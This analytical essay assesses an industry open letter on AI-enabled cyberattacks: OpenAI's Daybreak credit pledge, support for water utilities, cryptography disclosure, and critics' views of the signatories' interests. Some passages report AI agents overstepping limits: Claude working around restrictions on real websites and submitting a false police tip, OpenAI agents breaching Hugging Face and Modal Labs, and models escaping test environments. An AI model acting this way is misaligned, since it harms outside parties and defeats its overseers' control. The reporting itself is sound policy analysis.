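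OpenAI describes its $1 billion in different ways. Near the top of the announcement, the money covers access, training, technical support and partnerships. Further down, the full amount is for "subsidized Daybreak access", and the program's page, OpenAI's *Daybreak*, calls it "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* also treats it as credit for OpenAI's products. If the full amount is credit, the training is in addition to the $1 billion. If it also covers training, support and partnerships, the credits are worth less than that.

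#### Credits and cash

Credits can be spent only on what their issuer sells. A water utility could use $20,000 in credits to have a model read its logs and settings and recommend a secure gateway, but it would need other money to buy one. The same amount in cash could pay for installing the gateway or for a contractor to find forgotten modems.

Credits also cost the giver less than their face value. If OpenAI spent $40 on computing for every $100 of work it sells (an invented figure), a utility that used $20,000 in credits would cost the company $8,000, and unused credits would cost it nothing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* noted that OpenAI had given no list price, so outsiders can't work out how large the discount is.

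"Subsidized" may also mean that the customer pays part of the bill. On 10 September, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* offered American governments at every level half-price usage and waived the license fee, normally $15 per user per month. It is unclear whether OpenAI counts such discounts toward the billion. If it does, a county that spends $50,000 on half-price usage would add $50,000 to the amount OpenAI says it has given.

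When the credits run out, a utility that has built its routine around the model by March will have to start paying or go back to its old methods.

#### The sum per water system

Community water systems have to share the $1 billion with power companies, town halls, banks and defenders abroad. The Environmental Protection Agency counts roughly 50,000 of these systems in the United States. If they got a fifth of the money, which is a guess, and split it equally, each would have about $4,000. Even the full $1 billion would come to about $20,000 each.

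Credits worth $4,000 still buy a lot of AI use for a plant with two operators. One full-length attack on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so $4,000 would pay for about 47 runs of that size. The operators would run out of time to read the results long before they used up the credits. The Next Web made a similar point, writing that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers."

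The $1 billion would help these plants more as cash. If a gateway and a spare controller cost $10,000 per system, which is a guess, the money could equip all 40,000 small systems with $600 million left. One percent of the total, $10 million, would replace the federal support that MS-ISAC lost.

#### What has arrived

By 3 December, half of the six months had passed. At an even rate of use, defenders would have used about $500 million in credits by then. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much they have actually used or how many recipients are water utilities. OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, states that applying doesn't guarantee funding, access or a particular timeline.

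A billion dollars in credits may be hard to use up, judging by one published figure. NATO's communications agency uses OpenAI's cyber models to protect the alliance's networks, and *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reported that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI companies count to measure use.) At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $1.5 million. To use $1 billion in six months, defenders would have to spend about $167 million a month, or about 111 times as much. Even at $20 per million tokens, they would need about 28 times NATO's usage. OpenAI may therefore find it easier to offer the credits than to find enough defenders who can use them.

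The MS-ISAC pilot is more promising for small organizations because participants get guided training and hands-on help with checking findings, ranking them and arranging repairs. According to the Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs MS-ISAC, the pilot will include organizations of different sizes and skill levels and will produce guidance for others. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the pilot would last six months, so final results are unlikely before March.

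Neither organization has said how many defenders are taking part. The Next Web said the pilot was in "more than 40 states", but it seems to have confused the pilot with a meeting of utility companies that week, which OpenAI said had participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia.

Those participants provide essential services to over 165 million people, more than half of the US population. The 40,000 smallest water systems together supply about 23 million. Most of the people OpenAI counted must therefore be customers of larger utilities, which are more likely to have a security team already.

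The clearest example of delivered help came before the pledge. After the summer's attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical assistance. OpenAI says teams used this support to review settings, develop patches and confirm fixes without interrupting the water supply, which is the kind of help the letter asks for. But it didn't name the utilities or say how much of the $1 million they used, so nobody else can check how well it went.

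#### Ukraine's share

On 23 September, OpenAI agreed to give Ukraine's cyber defenders access to Daybreak. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids*, reported that the company was "pledging over $1 billion in subsidized tokens". This is probably the same billion OpenAI had already pledged, because it had said three weeks earlier that it would soon extend that offer to partner countries. If so, Ukraine is sharing the subsidy with American utilities.

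Ukraine may be better placed to use it. Dmytro Kushneruk, its consul general in San Francisco, said the country faces about 6,000 cyberattacks a year and wants AI to sort through logs, list systems and confirm vulnerabilities. Ukraine has been preparing for attacks on vital services since Russian hackers shut down part of its power supply in 2015, so it has experienced people who can act on what a model finds.

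The agreement came out at an event that OpenAI's *Daybreak: Strengthening Cyber Resilience with AI* (2026) had advertised as a chance for leaders to "define concrete commitments". The discussion lasted 25 minutes, and the only new commitment in Johnson's article is OpenAI's.

### Older programs and new ones

Other companies' help for defenders is harder to connect with the letter, mostly because it began earlier.

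Microsoft had already supported a pilot that combined cybersecurity training for water utilities with personal coaching. Its *New findings show how hands-on support can improve water sector cybersecurity* (2026) presented the results in March. The accompanying report, the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, advises organizers of future programs that "'Free' Is Not Enough" and that they should include hands-on technical help. This advice is relevant to any plan to give utilities free credits. The report also recommends adding cybersecurity to the training that operators need for their licenses.

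Anthropic's Project Glasswing and its Mythos code scans also predate the letter. Neither Google nor Amazon appears to have made a new pledge that specifies an amount.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Program or announcement | After the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Microsoft | Results of the coaching pilot for water utilities | No |
| April | Anthropic | Project Glasswing | No |
| 22 June | OpenAI | New Daybreak tools for patching software | No |
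| 21 August | Anthropic | Mythos scans of customers' own code | No |
| 3 September | OpenAI | $1 billion pledge, MS-ISAC pilot | Yes |
| 3 September | OpenAI's partners | More than 35 products and services | Yes |
| 10 September | OpenAI | Half-price usage for American governments | Yes, but it extends a 2025 federal offer |
| October | Anthropic | Three tiers of access for vetted defenders | Yes, but the program is older |
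| 22 October | Anthropic and Theorem | Security proofs for 123 software libraries | Yes |
| 12 November | OpenAI | Two new Daybreak products | Yes |

In *Daybreak: Tools for securing every organization in the world* (2026), OpenAI promised to speed up patching and bring in partners. OpenAI published it in June, before the August letter, so these promises were not a response to the letter.

The 35 partner products fulfill one of the letter's requests, to strengthen existing security tools with AI. A bank that already uses one of these tools may get a better version without learning a new one. But OpenAI calls the products "enterprise products and partner-operated services", and a small utility may not have any. The letter also asks for hands-on help in installing tools, which a product launch doesn't provide unless the seller sends somebody.

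The two tools OpenAI added in November are also useful to a security team but of little use to a plant without one. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026), one automates penetration tests, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses, and the other helps prepare patches faster.

OpenAI also said on 2 November that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. The letter recommends this kind of authorized testing, though the test protects OpenAI before anyone else.

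### Free feeds and services for towns

John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, thinks the signatories should have gone much further. In comments to CPO Magazine, Strand called the exchange of threat data "the one recommendation that actually has some teeth to it". The data would include rules for detecting attacks and "indicators of compromise", which are traces such as the address an intruder used. But Strand asked why companies that earn billions from security don't offer free threat feeds, or some free services to towns that can't afford them.

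Sharing a threat feed costs a company little because it has already collected the data for paying customers. The company might lose some sales, but few among towns that could never pay. Anyone can also check that a free feed is available by trying to download it.

The feed would help some towns more than others. A town whose firewall can read the feed and block the addresses automatically gains protection without extra work, but a town without a security employee gains almost nothing if someone has to compare the feed with the town's logs. Free services would solve this, but the company's staff would have to spend time on every town it helps.

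The cost still seems manageable. If each of the 38 security companies on the first-day list helped 100 small water systems at $10,000 per system, each would spend $1 million. Together they would reach 3,800 systems, nearly a tenth of all small water systems. That may be too much for a startup to spend, but the largest vendors could afford to help thousands of systems.

Strand acknowledged that some companies already do this and "deserve credit for it". Sophos, for example, released its collection of 20 million files for malware research in 2020. OpenAI's pledge, made a week after the letter, partly meets Strand's request by offering some towns a service below its usual price. But the service is a model, and Strand also asked for expertise, which is what a town without security staff lacks most.

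Some utilities want such help, but reaching them takes time. The Water Watch Center has offered utilities cyber help since August. By 23 November, more than 100 water systems had contacted it, and utilities in 26 states had signed up (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). That is a good start for a three-month-old center, but 100 systems are only about 0.2 percent of the national total. A vendor that wanted to follow Strand's advice could lend such a center a few engineers instead of looking for utilities itself.

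### The letter's three measures

The signatories asked security companies to measure progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. No signatory seems to have published all three measures since August, though some published figures come close to one of them.

In September, OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces in Daybreak. The Next Web suggested judging the pledge by whether that number grows to 20,000. Growth would show that access had spread, but approved organizations may never log in or may not repair the flaws they find.

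**Speed of containment.** Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July attack on its systems covers the intruders' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to TechInformed, so they were active for about four days. That figure is a rough starting point for comparison. If security companies published the same interval for all the attacks they handle, customers could see whether AI was shortening it. The companies would need to say when they start counting from. If an intruder spends three weeks inside a network and loses access an hour after the first alarm, a vendor that counts from the alarm could report a containment time of one hour.

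The best evidence on whether fixes work comes from Poland's incident response team, CERT Polska, which is not a signatory. Its researchers used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment and checked the findings on real systems. Zorz reported that after MikroTik released fixes, the team confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had seen. The finder, the manufacturer and the public can agree on what "fixed" means here, although customers still have to install the new version.

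ENISA, the European Union's cyber agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, used several frontier models to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed that 95 percent, or about 84, were real. This is good evidence about finding flaws, but some of the results may have come from other companies' models, and the figure doesn't show how many of the 84 have been repaired. In separate work with OpenAI's models, ENISA found four flaws in software used by EU institutions, and all four now have fixes.

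OpenAI also publishes a weekly chart of urgent and high-priority repairs in its own systems. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* warns in the chart's caption that marking a repair complete does not prove that the fix has been installed and independently verified. The same caveat applies to most companies' repair statistics.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic has also tried proving security properties of software, a stronger check than retesting fixes. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it had found.

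The proofs are mathematical arguments that a computer can check line by line. A proof can cover every input of a certain kind, not just the ones a test tries. For example, a function that reads a four-byte number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. Testing a million of them covers only 0.02 percent, and an attacker needs just one bad input among the rest. A proof can show that no input makes the function read the wrong memory.

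Verification used to take too much work for ordinary software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying 123 libraries in one project is therefore a big advance, and probably any signatory's most useful contribution to verified fixes since the letter.

But each proof covers only what it states. One shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, as long as the program does one thing at a time and the input is no larger than a set size. It wouldn't reveal a default password or a login page that lets everyone in. A device with an old copy of one of the 123 libraries also stays exposed until its maker updates it.

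The project would do more for the services named in the letter if those services helped Anthropic and Theorem choose the next libraries. A manufacturer of water controllers could list the open-source code in its products, and Claude could start with the parts that read data from the network. Anyone could then check whether the manufacturer had shipped the proven version.

### Private disclosure of weak cryptography

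The letter asks frontier AI companies to invest in private disclosure, which means telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI faced a case that didn't fit this procedure.

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

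An encryption method has no single maker who can send out a patch. Thousands of products may use it, and telling all their makers would be almost the same as telling everyone, so going to a government first was probably the best choice. Two competitors also published a joint statement, which is the sort of cooperation the letter calls for. Both companies rescheduled their own switch to the post-quantum standards for the first half of 2027.

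The main drawback of secrecy is that others can't tell what to fix first. Suppose a hospital has 300 devices that encrypt data. If it knew which algorithm was weak, it might find that only 20 devices used that algorithm and start with those. Without the name, it can ask its suppliers when they will support the post-quantum standards, but it has to treat all the older methods as potentially weak.

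The order of disclosure also favored one country. Britain's cyber agency learned of the discovery from the United States and confirmed it was valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Britain is a close US ally, so a hospital in Brazil or India will probably wait longer for advice. The letter calls for a "global response", and the next step would be a plan for telling other governments and the makers of affected products.

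### Accountable agents

The signatories also want AI companies to make sure people can trace agents and hold someone accountable for them. Anthropic had to do this for its own agents in October 2026, when *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

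Anthropic published these cases itself, called their impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. As a change in practice, the suspension is probably a better sign of accountability than a statement of principles. But a company learns less about how an agent behaves on the internet if it never gives the agent access.

Tracing the actions was slower. In one case, detecting and reporting the action took two months, which the affected police department called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic could eventually connect the action to Claude because it had records of its own tests. A website owner, by contrast, usually sees only a visitor's internet address, which may belong to a cloud provider with thousands of customers.

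OpenAI has tried to reduce such cases through training. It released a specialized security model on 5 November, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the limits researchers set. This may prevent some incidents, but it wouldn't help a website's owner identify an agent that ignored those limits.

An outsider could test traceability with a drill. With permission, an AI company would send an agent to a website run by a hospital or town. The website's staff, not knowing which company was involved, would try to find out whose agent it was and whom to call. If they could do so within a day, the letter's request would be nearly met. After Hugging Face announced its breach in July, the public waited five days to learn whose agent was involved.

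## Whether the signatories' interests weaken the warning

Many of the companies that signed the letter sell the tools it recommends, and some build the AI models that make the attacks easier. Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that called this a "conflicted position."

### The reception

News organizations from Ireland to India covered the letter, and several early reports repeated its forecast without disputing it. Security practitioners were more divided. Diana Kelley of Noma Security broadly agreed with the signatories, telling SiliconANGLE that a company's own AI agents are now part of its attack surface, meaning the places where an intruder can try to get in.

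Other readers were scornful. Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* begins with "Duh" and compares the letter to a "fear-mongering commercial" for AI security products. The article concedes that some of the advice is sound, including making agents traceable. In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, JB Branch, who directs AI policy at the consumer advocacy group, accused the companies of fighting regulation and then asking for help with dangers they had helped create.

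### "An arsonist selling fire extinguishers"

John Gallagher of Viakoo disliked the letter's timing. He told SiliconANGLE that a frontier developer invites a cynical reading when it keeps releasing stronger models while warning of disaster within months, "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers."

The comparison to someone who starts a fire and then sells extinguishers fits OpenAI better than it fits most signatories. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI sells Daybreak to defenders. But a bank that signed the letter neither created the threat nor sells protection against it. The threat also doesn't depend on OpenAI alone, since attackers could still download GLM-5.2 if OpenAI stopped releasing models tomorrow. And whether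 a defensive product works doesn't depend on who sells it.

Donald McFarlane of Xcape was more worried about public money. He told CPO Magazine that the letter had a little of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution" in it. He argued that if the signatories believe in the emergency, they should put in substantial resources of their own. A week later OpenAI pledged $1 billion, which partly answers his criticism, but most or all of the pledge is credits for OpenAI's own products.

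The letter's text partly supports McFarlane. Three of the six sentences addressed to governments, those about funding, trusted access programs and AI for essential services, cover measures that would probably bring signatories business. The advice to every organization looks less like a sales pitch because it recommends cheaper models for most of the work, which a company that only wanted to sell its most expensive model would be unlikely to do.

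flyingpenguin lists 17 organizations that OpenAI named in April as participants in its trusted access program, which allows a rough test of who wanted to promote such programs. Nine of them are technology or security companies, and seven of those nine signed the letter. The other eight are banks and investment firms, and only two of them signed. This is what one would expect if sellers were keener than buyers. But the numbers are small, banks may simply take longer to approve a public statement, and plenty of other financial firms did sign.

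The strongest reply to both Gallagher and McFarlane is that government agencies with nothing to sell have given similar warnings. The Five Eyes agencies did so in June, at least about what models would be able to do. Agencies can also gain from alarm, which may bring them larger budgets, but Britain's NCSC makes no money from sales of Daybreak. By November it was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, evidence that critics could not have had in August.

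This makes the forecast more believable but does not show that the signatories chose the right remedy. The NCSC's own advice is ordinary good practice, and a hospital can follow most of it without applying to an AI company.

### The labs' own failures

Jake Williams, a faculty member at IANS, told CPO Magazine that the major AI labs had recently failed to contain their own agents and that the letter looked to him like "a bit of shifting the narrative." He said the labs want the public to think that AI-powered break-ins are inevitable, not that the labs "screwed up."

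Williams is unfair to the letter on inevitability. The signatories say that defenders can make the digital world "much more secure" if they act decisively, and most of the text recommends actions. But they treat the danger as something that just happens "as models around the world become increasingly capable." That phrase leaves out that several signatories are making models more capable, and that two of them had lost control of models during tests that summer.

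OpenAI admitted its failure outside the letter. Brockman wrote ten days before the letter that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models, and in its report of 26 August the company criticized its own response. Such admissions are fairly good evidence because they embarrass the company. But a hospital director who reads only the letter will see neither.

If OpenAI meant the letter to distract from the breach, it failed. The New York Times report in The Irish Times followed the letter immediately with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Crellin began the DW article with models escaping their test environments. The Slashdot headline described the letter as a call to defend against "Rogue AI", although the signatories never mention models acting on their own.

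Branch of Public Citizen makes a similar accusation about blame but wrongly includes Meta. Branch names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies whose systems attacked others, then says "these same companies" are now issuing the warning. Meta did report an incident, but the company isn't on the 128-name copy of OpenAI's list of signatories. The accusation still holds for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Better containment at the labs would prevent only some of the attacks. CPO Magazine judged that the labs and their testing partners could have contained all the known incidents with better guardrails and monitoring. But locking down OpenAI's test machines wouldn't have stopped the attacks the NCSC described in November, which came from human attackers rather than lab tests. So Williams has found a serious gap in the letter, but that gap has little bearing on whether the letter's forecast is right.

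### Too many warnings

Williams also thought another warning would do no good. He said that people who understand the danger already know such messages mix real threats with hype, and that the others "won't be convinced by yet another scare blog."

An American security manager who followed the news closely could have read seven warnings in less than six months: the Five Eyes statement in June, the FBI and EPA's notice about water systems in July, the Siemens advisory and the letter in August, two British warnings in November and another in December. If the manager had stopped other projects for a month after each warning, there would have been no time left for those projects.

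OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also given people a reason to doubt such warnings. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in the spring, Altman accused the company of "fear-based marketing" and suggested that it might have exaggerated the risks, according to the crypto news site Coinlive. He added that stressing the dangers of AI helps justify leaving a few organizations in control of it. A few months later, OpenAI published its own warning and asked governments to expand programs in which companies like OpenAI decide who gets the strongest models.

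Altman may have had a good reason to change his mind, since the Hugging Face breach happened between his remarks in the spring and the August letter. Axios reported that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Even so, a reader who remembers those remarks might understandably not treat the letter as an emergency.

Engadget's writer made almost the opposite complaint to Williams's, that the warning should have come years earlier. They could both be right, if the industry said too little until the danger was obvious and then said too much.

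One reply to Williams is that a warning can be useful to people who already agree with it. A hospital's security chief can show the letter to the board when asking for money, and signatories such as Microsoft and Visa may impress the board more than the security chief does. This is plausible, but showing that it happened would require a survey of budgets. The water sector's slow response to CISA's advice about exposed controllers is a discouraging example.

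People are probably more likely to act on specific warnings. In July, the FBI and EPA told utilities which kind of equipment attackers were reaching and how to protect it. A plant operator can act on that the same afternoon, whereas someone told to "make cyber defense an immediate leadership priority" still has to work out what to do.

### What the signatories did not ask for

A Slashdot commenter wrote, "They could just not run that AI." The signatories don't discuss that option. They ask for stronger defenses but not for slower development, legal liability or outside oversight of AI companies. Branch argues that a threat serious enough for urgent government action also calls for binding rules, independent oversight and accountability.

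OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the idea of slowing down AI development before the letter came out. A month earlier, on 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement. On 29 July, the blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies had endorsed it.

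*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the tools as preparation in case a slowdown ever became necessary. The employees did not ask for a slowdown in July. A week after the cyber letter, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California went further in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on AI companies to agree immediately on a common pace of development, with third parties able to verify that they keep to it.

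| | Cyber defense letter | *Pacing the Frontier* | Legislators' statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 27 August | 28 July | 3 September |
| Signatories | More than 100 organizations | More than 1,100 employees on the first day | Five state legislators |
| Main worry | Attackers with AI | AI progress that people can't control | Developers who can't control their models |
| Main request | Money, tools and model access for defenders | Tools for pacing development later | An agreement on pacing now |
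| Outside checks on AI companies | No request | Mentions stronger oversight, no details | Verification by third parties |

*Pacing the Frontier* is in some ways better evidence of worry than the cyber letter, because an employee who owns shares in an AI company could lose money if development slowed, whereas a security company loses nothing by recommending more security. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them (267) anonymous. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories by early August.

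They were still a small minority of their colleagues, making up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff, according to figures quoted by thezvi. Senior people were overrepresented. Critics questioned these signatories' motives too, and some said the statement was motivated by profit. That suspicion isn't absurd, because a slowdown that bound everyone could protect the companies already in the lead.

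Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very advanced AI, thought the employees had played down the danger. He asked what good "security measures" would be against machines that can improve themselves. He was writing before the cyber letter, but his objection would apply even more to that letter, which consists almost entirely of security measures. The signatories could answer that their letter concerns attacks on hospitals in the coming months, against which security measures are plainly useful.

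#### Whether slowing down would help defenders

The slowdown that the letter's critics want added could also hurt defenders. If only closed developers stopped for three months, their lead of four to seven months over open-weight models could shrink to one to four months, and defenders with access to closed models would lose much of their head start. Open-weight developers might slow down too if they learn partly from the outputs of closed models, a practice that Amodei wants governments to restrict, but nobody could count on them slowing down.

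A slowdown that covered both kinds of developer would help more. A water plant that can install patches only twice a year would have time to fix one set of flaws before stronger models found the next. But attackers would keep the models they already have, so the plant would still have to take its controllers off the internet.

Such an agreement would be hard to reach. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle, since it restricts what competitors may agree to do. This is one reason to involve a government. Gottheimer (2026), a member of the US Congress, backed the employees' request in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and also called for "clear, mandatory rules", which they had not requested.

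#### Liability and oversight

Neither liability nor outside oversight would shorten defenders' head start, so it is harder to excuse the signatories for leaving both out. If OpenAI had expected to pay for any damage, the staff who let its test continue despite a warning in June would have had one more reason to stop it, though we can't know whether they would have.

In their defense, the signatories also gave duties to AI companies, including their own. But under the letter, nobody checks whether the companies carry out these duties. The White House accord has since added outside auditors, which the signatories had not asked for.

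The signatories may also have kept the letter narrow to get more signatures. thezvi defended the mild wording of *Pacing the Frontier* by arguing that a stronger text would have had fewer and less important supporters. A bank's lawyers would probably approve a request for better cyber defense more quickly than a position on AI liability. This may explain the omission, but the omission could still do harm, because a government that took the letter as a complete plan would spend money on defense and leave the developers' incentives unchanged.

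Branch's statement says that the companies spend millions trying to weaken or block safeguards, but it names no bill and doesn't say how much each company spent. Readers would need those details to compare each company's lobbying with what it signed in August.

### How to discount for interest

The signatories' commercial interests don't make their forecast false, and those interests would not matter if readers could check the forecast themselves. In August 2026, though, readers had to rely mostly on the signatories' word, so it was reasonable to trust them less because of what they sell.

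A made-up example shows how much a commercial interest can weaken a warning. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that attacks will rise sharply. A security company would warn you 90 percent of the time if that were true, but also 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because warnings help sales. Its warning should raise your estimate only to 60 percent. If an agency would warn you 90 percent of the time if it were true but only 20 percent of the time if it weren't, its warning should raise your estimate to about 82 percent. Warnings from a hundred security companies with the same incentive don't count as a hundred separate warnings.

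Evidence from outside the companies also supports some of the letter's claims better than others. AISI's tests support the claims that models are getting better at hacking and that open-weight models are not far behind. British, Swiss and Italian agencies have confirmed that attackers use AI agents. There is much less independent evidence that giving defenders stronger models will make hospitals and water plants safer, which is the claim AI companies stand to earn the most from. Polish and EU teams have used such models to find real security flaws, but those teams are experts, and a plant with two operators may not get the same results.

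For the recommendations, one can ask who earns money from each and whether it would be worth following even if attacks didn't increase:

| Recommendation | Who would earn from it | If attacks don't increase |
|---|---|---|
| Fix old flaws and limit permissions | Security firms, though staff can do much of it | Still worth doing |
| Protect equipment that can't be patched | Contractors and sellers of gateways | Still worth doing |
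| Fund services without staff or budget | Contractors and security firms | Still worth doing, since the July water attacks apparently didn't need AI |
| Search code with cheap AI models | AI companies, including some that didn't sign | Worth trying if someone can fix what the models find |
| Expand trusted access programs faster | OpenAI, Anthropic and their partners | Less urgent |
| Put cyber defense ahead of nearly all other work | Security firms and AI companies | Hard to justify for long |

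The last two rows depend most on the forecast, so they need the strongest evidence. A hospital that isn't sure about the forecast could start with the first two rows now. If a salesperson quotes the letter to sell it an AI tool, the hospital could ask for a six-month contract instead of a three-year one and see how many flaws its staff fix.
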